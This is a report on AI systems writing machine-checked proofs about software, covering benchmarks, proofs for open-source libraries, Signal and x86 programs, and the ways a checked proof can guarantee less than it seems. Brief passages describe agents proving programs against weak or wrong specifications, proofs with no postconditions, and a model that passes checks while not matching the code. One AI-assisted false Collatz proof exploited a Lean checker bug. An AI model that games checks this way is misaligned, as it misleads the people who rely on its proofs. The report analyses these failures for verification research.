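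Agents do better when each task covers one function. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from operating systems, storage systems and other Rust software verified with Verus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 81% of them using an ordinary coding agent with access to Verus, its standard library and a tool that detects cheating. It did worse in a more elaborate system the researchers designed to guide models through proof strategies, although that system helped weaker models.

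Its worst result, 37%, was on a controller for managing groups of servers. Many of those proofs need an inductive invariant. The property that people care about may hold in every state the system reaches, but knowing that it holds now is not always enough to prove that it holds after the next step. The prover then has to come up with a stronger property that each step preserves, and Sonnet often failed to find one. In another project, it kept trying to access definitions that the programmers had deliberately hidden, even though the available lemmas were sufficient.

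Some failed proof attempts revealed errors in the lemmas themselves. One unfinished lemma stated that if you remove the first item from a list, its value no longer occurs in the list. After Verus rejected several proofs, Sonnet identified [1, 1] as a counterexample and proposed adding the condition that the list has no duplicates. It suggested corrections to five lemmas in that file, and human experts confirmed all five. The experts' partial work also helped Sonnet, which completed 16 of 17 unfinished proofs with it but only six without it.

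An existing proof helps agents even more. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The scale is impressive, but a port can reuse the original's definitions and lemmas, so it is weaker evidence that agents can find a new system's invariants.

### The newest scores

EasyProver combines several of these ideas. A main agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training, assigns lemmas or alternative strategies to sub-agents, which can create sub-agents of their own. Each sub-agent works on its own copy of the project and returns only what it found, so failed attempts do not take up space in the main agent's memory. The hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents.

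The table compares EasyProver with earlier provers on benchmarks that supply the program. On the first four benchmarks, EasyProver's figure includes tasks where it disproved the stated theorem, while the earlier provers' figures include only proofs.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier prover | EasyProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 introductory programming exercises | 68.8% (Goedel-Code-Prover) | 100% |
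| AlgoVeri | 77 classical algorithms | 62.3% (Goedel-Code-Prover) | 100% |
| CLEVER | 161 programming problems | 54.0% (Goedel-Code-Prover) | 79.0% of the 143 that work in its version of Lean |
| NTP4VC | 600 industrial proof obligations | 3.0% (best specialised prover) | 99.5% |
| AEGIS | 2,000 statements about Rust programs | none | 52.7% |

A refutation is a useful result because it shows that a program and its specification do not match. Ganguly and colleagues cite an earlier system, Harmonic's Aristotle, which proved 160 of the VERINA tasks and refuted 23. Goedel-Code-Prover's random tests also disproved 23. About one in eight VERINA tasks therefore seems to be false as stated, even though experts curated them.

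Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS because the older benchmarks had become too easy. AI agents wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. The proofs must handle fixed-size integers, loops and possible failures, as the SymCrypt proofs do. Given 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 84.1% of those about edge cases, such as empty inputs, but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. Some of the statements it didn't prove could be false, since an AI agent wrote them, and it might have proved others with more time.

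Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean alone, so it is unclear how much of this progress comes from EasyProver's design. The VeruSAGE result, in which a strong model did better with an ordinary coding agent, suggests that much of it could come from the model. Either way, these scores show that the poor result for Lean in 2025 did not reflect a lasting limit on what AI can prove in Lean.

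### Why equivalent programs can differ

Two programs that compute the same thing can need very different proofs. In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) had models write four solutions to each of 73 programming tasks, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion (where a function calls itself on a smaller input). All 292 solutions passed their tests. The models then tried to prove them correct in Why3, a verification tool that uses SMT solvers.

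The models proved 84 of the 146 recursive versions and 70 of the 146 versions with loops, a larger difference than the one between arrays and lists. Specifications often define a property recursively, so the proof of a recursive program can follow the same structure one call at a time. A loop needs an invariant that summarises what the program has done so far. Before the models could revise their proofs, they had proved 58 recursive versions and 38 with loops. This wider gap suggests that many of the loops were missing invariants rather than intrinsically hard to verify.

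Trying several versions therefore helps slightly. The models proved at least one version for 49 tasks, compared with 44 for the best single type (recursion over arrays). Agents in the Vero study sometimes used the same freedom to replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. In five such cases they proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. But the replacements were less efficient, which could make them a poor choice for software that has to be fast.

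### Writing the specification as well

When the AI system also writes the specification, the checker cannot establish whether the program solves the right problem. Early results were poor even without counting that risk. According to the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, leading models such as OpenAI's o3-mini passed under 4% of the tasks in *VerifyThisBench* (2025), which requires models to write a specification, program and proof from a description in ordinary language.

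Yu and Martins took this route too. Their models first wrote each specification and had to prove that it gave the right answers on seven examples. Later steps were not supposed to change it. An AI reviewer then compared the specifications with the original descriptions and flagged ten possible mismatches among the 292 finished versions. Yu and Martins checked these by hand and found that only one specification was too weak. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the reviewer may have missed errors. The study also covered only tasks about whole numbers and sequences, and kept only those for which the models had already produced an acceptable specification.

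### Has AI made verification mainstream?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most systems the expected cost of bugs had been lower than the cost of proving there were none, and that cheap machine-written proofs would reverse this. He also expected AI-generated code to increase demand for verification, since he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He expected specialist guidance to be needed for a few more years, and thought that culture would soon hold verification back more than technology would.

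A year later, the technical part of the prediction looks accurate. Provers that could solve only a few percent of the problems in some benchmarks now solve nearly all of them, and Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries show that the methods work on more than exercises. Kleppmann also expected the difficulty to move from proofs to specifications. The evidence from the weak Dafny tasks that Tan found and the faulty tasks in VERINA is consistent with this.

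Adoption is further behind. In May 2026 Tan said that verification still protected only a narrow set of critical components, such as kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorisation systems, while most of the software around them shipped without proofs. The work at Microsoft and Apple fits that description, since both verified cryptographic code. Verification was not yet a normal part of software engineering in 2026, but Kleppmann gave no date beyond "the foreseeable future", so it is too early to call him wrong.

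## Machine-written proofs about software already in use

In autumn 2026, three projects used AI systems to prove properties of software whose developers had not planned to verify it. Anthropic and the company Theorem worked on open-source libraries, Google DeepMind on the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal, and the security firms Zellic and V12 on programs for ordinary PC processors. All three projects proved theorems about compiled machine code, the instructions that a processor executes. Microsoft and Apple mostly worked from source code instead.

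### Why prove things about machine code

Microsoft's proofs assume that the Rust compiler is correct, and Apple's assume the same of a C compiler. A proof about the compiled program doesn't need this assumption because it starts from the compiler's output.

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program, even when the compiler has no bugs. C programmers sometimes use the test a + b < a to detect overflow when adding two positive integers, expecting the sum to wrap round to a negative number. But the C standard leaves such an overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the test. A proof that assumes integers wrap round would then rely on a check that the compiled program lacks.

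Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that verifying machine code also lets one method cover programs from many languages and compilers, including parts written directly in machine instructions. He adds that a complete model of the machine is simpler than a complete model of the source language, so less has to be taken on trust.

The processor model describes the computer's state: its memory, its registers (a few dozen small storage slots inside the processor) and the address of the next instruction. It also defines how each instruction changes that state. For example, the corrected midpoint formula from binary search, lo + (hi − lo)/2, has a correct four-instruction translation for RISC-V, an open processor design. Registers a0 and a1 hold lo and hi at the start, and a0 holds the answer at the end.

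| Instruction | a0 | a1 |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1,500,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 |
| Subtract a0 from a1 | 1,500,000,000 | 500,000,000 |
| Shift a1 right by one bit, which halves it | 1,500,000,000 | 250,000,000 |
| Add a1 to a0 | 1,750,000,000 | 250,000,000 |
| Return to the caller | 1,750,000,000 | 250,000,000 |

These instructions are stored in memory as numbers. The first is 40A585BB in hexadecimal, and the model includes the rules for decoding it. The proof goes through the same steps for arbitrary values of lo and hi. In the model, 32-bit addition wraps around on overflow, as the real instruction does.

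Whole programs are much harder to verify, because compilation removes most of the structure that programmers rely on. Variables no longer have names or types. A loop becomes a jump to an earlier address, so its invariant has to describe what the relevant registers and memory locations contain each time the program reaches that address. Any instruction that writes to memory could overwrite unrelated data, including a function's return address, so the proof has to rule this out for every write.

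People have known how to write such proofs for years, but few had the patience to do it. A researcher at zkSecurity describes wanting to try the approach in a 2013 paper on verifying assembly code (machine code in readable form), but finding that the proofs took too much manual labour. The researcher now has AI agents write both the RISC-V code and the Lean proofs.

A program also depends on the operating system. To read a file, it makes a system call, which hands control to Linux. Linux then puts data in the program's memory and a result in a register. The proof therefore needs a model of everything Linux might do in response, including returning an error. If the model omits an error that Linux can return, the proof does not cover that case.

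Engineers can use an existing RISC-V processor model instead of writing one from scratch. A dedicated group maintains the model, which is written in Sail, a language for defining instruction sets. The Ethereum Foundation treats this model as the final authority in its RISC-V proofs, but still lists the conversion from Sail to Lean among the things it has to trust, along with the theorem statements and any axioms.

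The main drawback of proofs about machine code is that each one covers only one exact sequence of bytes. Using a newer compiler or targeting a different processor produces different bytes, which need their own proof. A proof about source code carries over more easily, but someone then has to show that it also holds for the compiled program.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used testing to connect their proofs to the real software. They had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy functions line by line into Lean from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Before proving anything about a copy, the agents ran it and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the result. So far, 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, have passed this review. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them on ways that ordinary Python code can crash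 the interpreter or corrupt memory. However, the theorems are about the copies, and a copy could differ from the original on an input that nobody tested.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The libraries in Anthropic and Theorem's project are all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. Each library there comes with fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to some of the library's functions. For a library that reads image files, a fuzz test might treat the input as an image file and try to decode it.

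Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem about the compiled program. According to EconoTimes, the theorem states that on the modelled RISC-V machine, the program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Taken literally, this also means the program cannot run forever on such an input. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them against the theorem statements.

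Starting from fuzz tests was sensible because it largely avoided the problem of writing specifications. The libraries' developers had already decided which functions to test, and nearly everyone agrees that a program should not crash or misuse memory. However, the result covers only what the tests exercise. If a test only decodes images, the theorem does not cover the functions that resize or save them.

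A proof can find a flaw that years of fuzzing missed. Suppose, for example, that an image decoder calculates the memory it needs by multiplying width by height by four bytes per pixel, and stores the result in 32 bits. An image of 32,768 by 32,768 pixels needs exactly 2^32 bytes, which wraps round to zero. The decoder then reserves no memory and writes the image over other data. A fuzzer finds this only if it tries a suitable pair of dimensions in a file valid enough for the decoder to reach the multiplication. A proof has to cover every possible width and height, so the attempt fails at the multiplication until someone adds a check.

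Fuzzers had already been running on these libraries, yet Anthropic reports that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Claude also patched bugs as it went, which affects how to read the total of 123. Where a library needed a patch, the theorem applies to the patched code, and an older copy on someone's computer may still contain the flaw.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 for each entry point, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The average entry point therefore took nearly four times as many lines as the original proof of the whole seL4 kernel.

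The comparison with seL4 is rough, because seL4's proof established a stronger property, full functional correctness, and did so for C code rather than machine code. Working with machine code accounts for some of the difference. The compiled program also includes the routines it uses from the standard C library, such as those that reserve memory, and the theorem covers them too. AI-written proofs may also be longer than necessary because nobody has to read them. Still, the work took a few weeks, whereas seL4's proof took 20 person-years.

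#### How far the guarantee reaches

Each condition in the theorem excludes something that happens on real computers. The model has only one thread, or sequence of instructions, running at a time. Many applications call a library from several threads at once, and two threads that change the same data can corrupt it even if each would be safe alone. The model also gives the program a fixed amount of memory. On a machine with less available, a memory request that succeeds in the model could fail, and programs often handle such failures badly.

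The largest gap is between the modelled RISC-V machine and the computers people use. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs instead cover programs built with musl, a smaller C library, and linked statically, so that all their library code is in one file.

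This gap can hide bugs. In C, a "char" is a one-byte number, and whether it can be negative depends on the platform. It ranges from 0 to 255 on RISC-V Linux and from −128 to 127 on x86 Linux. Suppose a program uses a char from its input as a position in a table of 256 items. If the byte is 200, the RISC-V version reads item 200, but the x86 version reads item −56, which is outside the table. A proof that the RISC-V program is safe could therefore be correct even though the same source code has a memory error on x86, which most servers use.

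Most memory errors don't depend on the platform in this way. A library that writes past the end of an array because it never checks a length will usually do so on every processor. So even for x86 users, the proofs are good, though not conclusive, evidence that the source code has no such errors along the tested paths.

The specification's definition of a memory error also matters. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array usually continues with whatever data is there and may exit normally. The Heartbleed flaw, which came to light in 2014, leaked passwords and secret keys from web servers this way without crashing them. A theorem about normal exit alone would not rule out such a leak, so ruling out memory errors requires a separate condition in the specification or checks in the program itself. Anthropic is publishing more of the trusted base, the proofs for programs that needed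 no changes, and the specifications that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to verify the work.

A library proven never to crash could still read the number 0.5 as 5. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper compares four ways of finding such bugs with language models, of which the simplest worked best. But finding some logic bugs, unlike proving a theorem, does not show that none remain.

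### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind chose a smaller target than Anthropic did and proved much more about it. Its system, AlphaProof Code, worked on libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption. The specification for libsignal has to define what privacy means when an attacker controls the network.

#### What the protocol promises

A conversation on Signal begins with a handshake called PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone downloads several public keys that Bob's phone has already uploaded to Signal's server. It then uses Diffie–Hellman, a method in which each person combines their own secret with the other's public key and both arrive at the same number. Alice's phone also sends Bob a random secret, protected by a newer method that should withstand quantum computers. Both phones derive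 the secret key from the Diffie–Hellman results and the random secret.

The newer method is there because a future quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman. In *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol*, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues explain that PQXDH is designed to protect messages from an attacker who records them today and decrypts them once such a computer exists.

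After the handshake, the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. For each message, the phone puts its current key through a one-way function to produce a message key and a new current key, then deletes the old ones. Someone who steals the phone's current key cannot run the function backwards to read earlier messages, a property called forward secrecy. The thief could still compute later keys, so the phones regularly exchange fresh secrets and mix them into the keys, using both Diffie–Hellman and a method designed to resist quantum computers. A thief who does not learn the fresh secrets cannot compute the new keys, a property called post-compromise security.

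#### Symbolic and computational proofs

There are two established ways to prove that such a protocol is secure, and AlphaProof Code used both.

In a symbolic proof, messages are expressions and encryption is perfect. The attacker can intercept, replay and replace anything on the network, but can only derive new information by fixed rules, which allow a message to be decrypted only with its key. The proof shows that no sequence of steps, however long, gives the attacker a secret.

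Symbolic proof is a good way to find mistakes in how the parts of a protocol fit together. For example, Bob signs some of his public keys, and Alice's phone is supposed to check the signatures. If the check were missing, a malicious server could send Alice its own keys in place of the ones Bob signed. A symbolic proof would expose any secret the attacker could derive as a result. But it would miss an attack that exploits mathematical weaknesses in the encryption, because it assumes there are none.

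A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program that runs in a realistic amount of time. A standard definition of secrecy uses a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one, picked at random, and guesses which was encrypted. The encryption is secure if no realistic attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

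The proof shows that any attacker who wins this game could be turned into a program that solves a problem thought to be infeasible, such as breaking Diffie–Hellman. It also bounds the attacker's advantage, which is how far the chance of winning exceeds one half. For example, if each of 1,024 messages adds at most 2^−80, the total is at most 2^−70, or less than one in a billion trillion. The proof assumes that the underlying problem is infeasible, which nobody has proved for the methods Signal uses.

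According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers without a quantum computer. A separate symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum attacker. A symbolic proof can represent such an attacker by adding a rule that breaks Diffie–Hellman. Protection against quantum computers has therefore been proved only for the handshake, using the weaker, symbolic kind of proof.

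#### From the protocol to the program

In an earlier analysis of Signal's design, Bhargavan and colleagues, who include a Signal employee, found weaknesses in the written specification of PQXDH. Attackers could not exploit them in the app because of choices its programmers had made. But a programmer can also break a sound design by leaving out a single check, so someone has to prove both that the design is secure and that the code follows it.

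Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how their system divides this work:

1. An AI agent writes the specifications in Lean with guidance from human experts, who approve them.
2. A formal model defines the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones.
3. A team of AI agents writes the proofs without human help.
4. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's proof checker accepts it against the approved specification.

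The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean in a four-week project. The web summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". But *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), which reported the announcement the day it appeared, gives over six million, so the lower number is probably out of date.

The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still about three times the length of the seL4 kernel. A mistake in these lines could make the theorems meaningless. Some of the lines define AArch64 instructions, so other projects could reuse them and share the work of checking them.

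Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their result as the first to connect protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. This matters because a proof about code that researchers have rewritten would not cover the version people run.

#### Two restored bugs

The proofs revealed no new vulnerabilities in the parts they covered, according to a Wired report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). That is reassuring about Signal, but proving a theorem too weak to rule anything out would also reveal none.

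DeepMind's researchers therefore put two bugs that had been fixed long ago back into test versions of the program. In each case the system produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. Such a proof is stronger evidence of a fault than a failed attempt to prove the theorem, which might only mean that the agents stopped too soon. It also shows that the violated theorem is not trivial, because a trivial theorem would still hold for the faulty program.

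Two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance. The test also used only the symbolic theorems, so it gives no similar reassurance about the computational ones. In a more convincing test, outsiders would plant bugs that the specification's designers had not seen.

#### What the proofs leave out

The verified program is a small command-line tool, linked with libsignal, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation and side channels as outside the proof. Side channels include timing leaks, which Microsoft and Apple also left to testing. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol too, but the proof does not cover its software.

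Key generation is the most serious omission within the cryptography itself. The security theorems are meaningful only if attackers cannot predict the keys. In 2008, a faulty change to a cryptographic library in Debian, a version of Linux, came to light. The library could produce only about 32,768 different keys of a given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A proof that assumed random keys would still have been valid for software using those keys, but it would not have protected the software's users.

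For most people the apps matter just as much, and an app could upload a copy of each message before encrypting it without contradicting any theorem about libsignal. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review, so the method reduced the need for human judgement without removing it. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work had increased his confidence in the privacy protections in Signal's code.

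Signal is also involved in a separate project, Signal Shot, to verify the protocol's Rust source code. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes it as a joint effort with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation. The project uses Aeneas, the translator behind the SymCrypt proofs. The theorems would rely on Aeneas and the Rust compiler being correct, but they would apply to every processor for which the compiler works correctly, and Signal's engineers could relate them to the code they write.

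### A complete run on an x86 processor

Zellic and V12 address one of the gaps that Anthropic and Theorem left, the lack of proofs for the processors and C library that most Linux servers use. They began in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on October 30. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a static x86 program built with glibc from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

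Much of the difficulty comes from what runs before "main", where the programmer's own code begins. On x86, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching "main" as musl does on RISC-V. It also selects versions of common routines to suit the processor. The version it selected of a routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, while musl's version on RISC-V has 14 instructions with 4 branches.

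The theorem is that every run that reaches "main" ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck during start-up, but even then the theorem limits what the program can output. The proof assumes one thread, the exact processor model of the researchers' test machine, and a Linux system that never refuses certain requests for memory. These are narrow conditions, and the researchers call the release a research preview. It shows that proofs about x86 and glibc are feasible, but not yet that they can cover hundreds of libraries.

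### What users of these programs can conclude

Anyone who wants to rely on one of these theorems should first check that they have the exact program it was proved about, by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the files. Most people would find that their copy differs because it comes from another compiler or runs on another processor, so for them the proofs are evidence about code that closely resembles their own.

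| Program | What a user may conclude | What a user may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 123 libraries | The verified RISC-V build does not crash or misuse memory when an input under 64 megabytes arrives through a verified entry point, given one thread and the modelled amount of memory. | That its answers are correct, that its other functions are safe, or that the copy on an ordinary PC or phone has the same guarantee. |
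| Signal | In the verified test program, one-to-one messages have the proved secrecy and authenticity properties against attackers without quantum computers, if the keys are unpredictable and the cryptographic assumptions hold. The handshake also stays secret from a future quantum attacker in the symbolic model. | That the phone app or group chats are secure, that the app generates good keys, or that nothing leaks through timing. |
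| Zellic and V12's x86 program | On the modelled processor and Linux system, every run that reaches "main" ends as specified. | That every run gets past start-up, or that the result holds on a different processor. |

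## How a checked proof can fail to guarantee what people want

Anthropic and Theorem published the conditions on their library proofs, so a careful reader can see the limits of the guarantee. Other gaps are harder to notice. A checker can accept a proof whose specification is much weaker than it looks, or whose model doesn't match the program. The program can also depend on faulty code that nobody verified, and occasionally the checker is wrong.

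### What "sorted" leaves out

An engineer who wants a program to sort a list of numbers might write the postcondition that the output is in order, meaning that out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. So does a program that always returns [1, 2, 3]. A checker would correctly accept a proof that either program meets the postcondition, even though neither sorts its input.

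The engineer also has to require that each value occurs the same number of times in the output as in the input. If the specification only required every value in either list to occur in the other, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], which would be a serious fault in a list of payments. Once the counts have to match, any list of numbers has only one correct output.

The specification still doesn't limit how the program sorts the list. The program could try one ordering after another until it finds the sorted one. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 billion billion orderings, which would take up to 77 years to check at a billion a second. The program would still be correct, and an engineer could prove that it always finishes. If the proof treats memory as unlimited, the program could also need more memory than any computer has.

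The specification also doesn't prevent leaks through timing. Insertion sort, which moves each item into place among those before it, makes 999 comparisons on 1,000 numbers that are already in order and 499,500 if they are in reverse. Someone who times the program therefore learns roughly how ordered the list was, even if its contents are secret.

An engineer can add requirements for all of this, though a limit on timing needs a model of how long operations take. Each addition makes the specification longer and harder to review. Nobody can prove that a list of requirements is complete, because completeness depends on what people want from the program.

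### Vacuous proofs

A theorem can also be vacuous, which means it guarantees nothing because its precondition never holds. "If A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so if no input meets the precondition, every program satisfies the specification.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave the models a deliberately wrong step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) One model's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and a false premise implies anything, so the wrong step became provable.

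A specification can be too weak and too restrictive at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it, and the verifier accepted the proof. The postcondition only requires that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter, so a program that turned b into Q would pass. The postcondition also puts no limit on what happens to capitals. The precondition excludes "+", so the proof guarantees nothing for that input, even though the method handles it correctly.

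### Two audits of specifications

Researchers who test AI-written programs often report how many the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this one number hides three kinds of failure. Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list:

- **Rejected proof.** The verifier finds a gap or an error.
- **No link to the specification.** The verifier accepts the program, but its postcondition doesn't refer to any property defined in the separate specification file. Often it has no postcondition, so there is nothing to prove about the largest number.
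- **Wrong specification.** The postcondition refers to a property called "MaxCorrect", but that property only requires the result to be at least zero. The program returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], and the proof goes through.

To measure how often proofs lack a link to the specification, researchers reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the specification. That last figure was 2.7% and 2.3% on two other sets of problems. For most of these programs, Dafny had proved basic facts, such as that they finish, but nothing general about their answers.

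The 1.9% figure calls for some caution because the test checks only a postcondition's form. A good postcondition, such as "the result is twice x", fails the test if it is written directly into the program, while one that names a property that is always true passes. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that the method's standard prompt contains an example with no postcondition, which Claude probably imitated. The audit is therefore better evidence about how researchers report results than about how well Claude can write specifications.

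One study looked for wrong specifications in programs from its own system, VCG, which rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests, and the totals don't show which caused the most failures.

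Programs that gave right answers often had poor specifications. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed a stricter series of checks. One of these checks tests whether the postcondition rejects wrong answers.

People write faulty specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, one of the benchmarks used to test EasyProver. Each of its 161 entries has a plain-language description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. An AI system must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove the program correct. Three agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, attempted every entry and reported any reference specification that appeared wrong.

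The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 references. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding, so the result doesn't rest only on the judgment of AI models.

In 48 of the 80 entries, the author made a mistake in writing Lean. The most common, in 15 entries, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, the requirement "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest item" becomes "the list is not empty and the result is its largest item", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. In another 12, the author grouped an expression in the wrong order. Misreading the description caused 21 errors.

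Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For most of the rest, the agents wrote a program that met the flawed specification and proved that it did. This happened 34 times with Claude, 33 with GPT-5.4 and 24 with Kimi, and was more common when the error weakened the specification. A successful proof is therefore poor evidence that the specification is right.

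### A correct proof about the wrong model

When an AI system reads a program and writes a mathematical model of it, the model may describe a different program. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus cite, researchers asked Claude to model part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The code uses a published algorithm called Raft to keep the copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every automated check but had little to do with etcd's code, which may contain mistakes that the paper does not.

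When leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. One description of the coordination software ZooKeeper kept old votes that the real code overwrites.

A fixed translation program such as Aeneas is safer than an AI translator. It can also contain mistakes, but correcting a faulty rule fixes it for every later translation. When an AI system does the translating, engineers can at least run the translated model and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results, as Andrews and Zhang did with CPython.

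The model of the machine can also be wrong. Proofs normally assume that memory keeps its contents until some instruction changes them. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker accesses some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells change, which can corrupt the data of a program with a valid proof of memory safety. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* mentions this attack as a reason for humility. Models of the physical or social world are even harder to get right.

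### The verified zlib and the code around it

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about it. Lean's creator, de Moura, presented the result in the talk *Lean* (2026) with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original.

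*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, the program in its title. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults outside it.

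The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. A 156-byte ZIP file can list its contents as that size, which makes the program reserve 23 bytes and then read in more data than they can hold. Every version of Lean at the time had this bug.

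The other fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It uses the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The theorem about compressing and decompressing is still true. It concerns two mathematical functions written in Lean, and neither fault produces data that those functions fail to restore. The buffer overflow shows that the compiled program can behave differently from the functions, because the proof assumes that the runtime is correct. The proofs about compiled open-source libraries avoid this particular gap because they cover the routines that reserve memory.

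Despite the phrase "every possible input", the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it gives no protection against a file that an attacker has made by hand. It would also be true of a program that "compressed" data by returning it unchanged, though lean-zip has other proofs that deal with the compression format. Still, 105 million attempts to find a memory error in the verified code failed, which is a good result for a kind of program that has had many such errors when written in C.

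### Faults and tricks in the checker

If a checker accepts a single contradiction, a contributor can use it to prove any theorem, because everything follows from a contradiction. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that the proof checker Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

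*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the flaw to the simplified version of a data type that Lean's checker builds when the type is nested inside another. This version omitted parameters that the type never uses, so the checker never examined them and could accept a nonsensical one. Lean normally rejects such definitions before they reach the checker, but Kumar's file contained a program that passed one directly to the checker. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

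A second checker did not help in this case. Nanoda, which a different programmer wrote in another language, examined the parameters properly but had an unrelated bug, and the false proof exploited both that bug and Lean's. Nanoda's bug already had a fix, but a version from a week earlier still accepted the proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the Lean bug could also be used to get past comparator, the tool the manual recommends for checking untrusted proofs.

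AI is finding such bugs quickly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes the previous release, which fixed a different flaw that a researcher had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz episode, an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity found several more, all of which nanoda caught.

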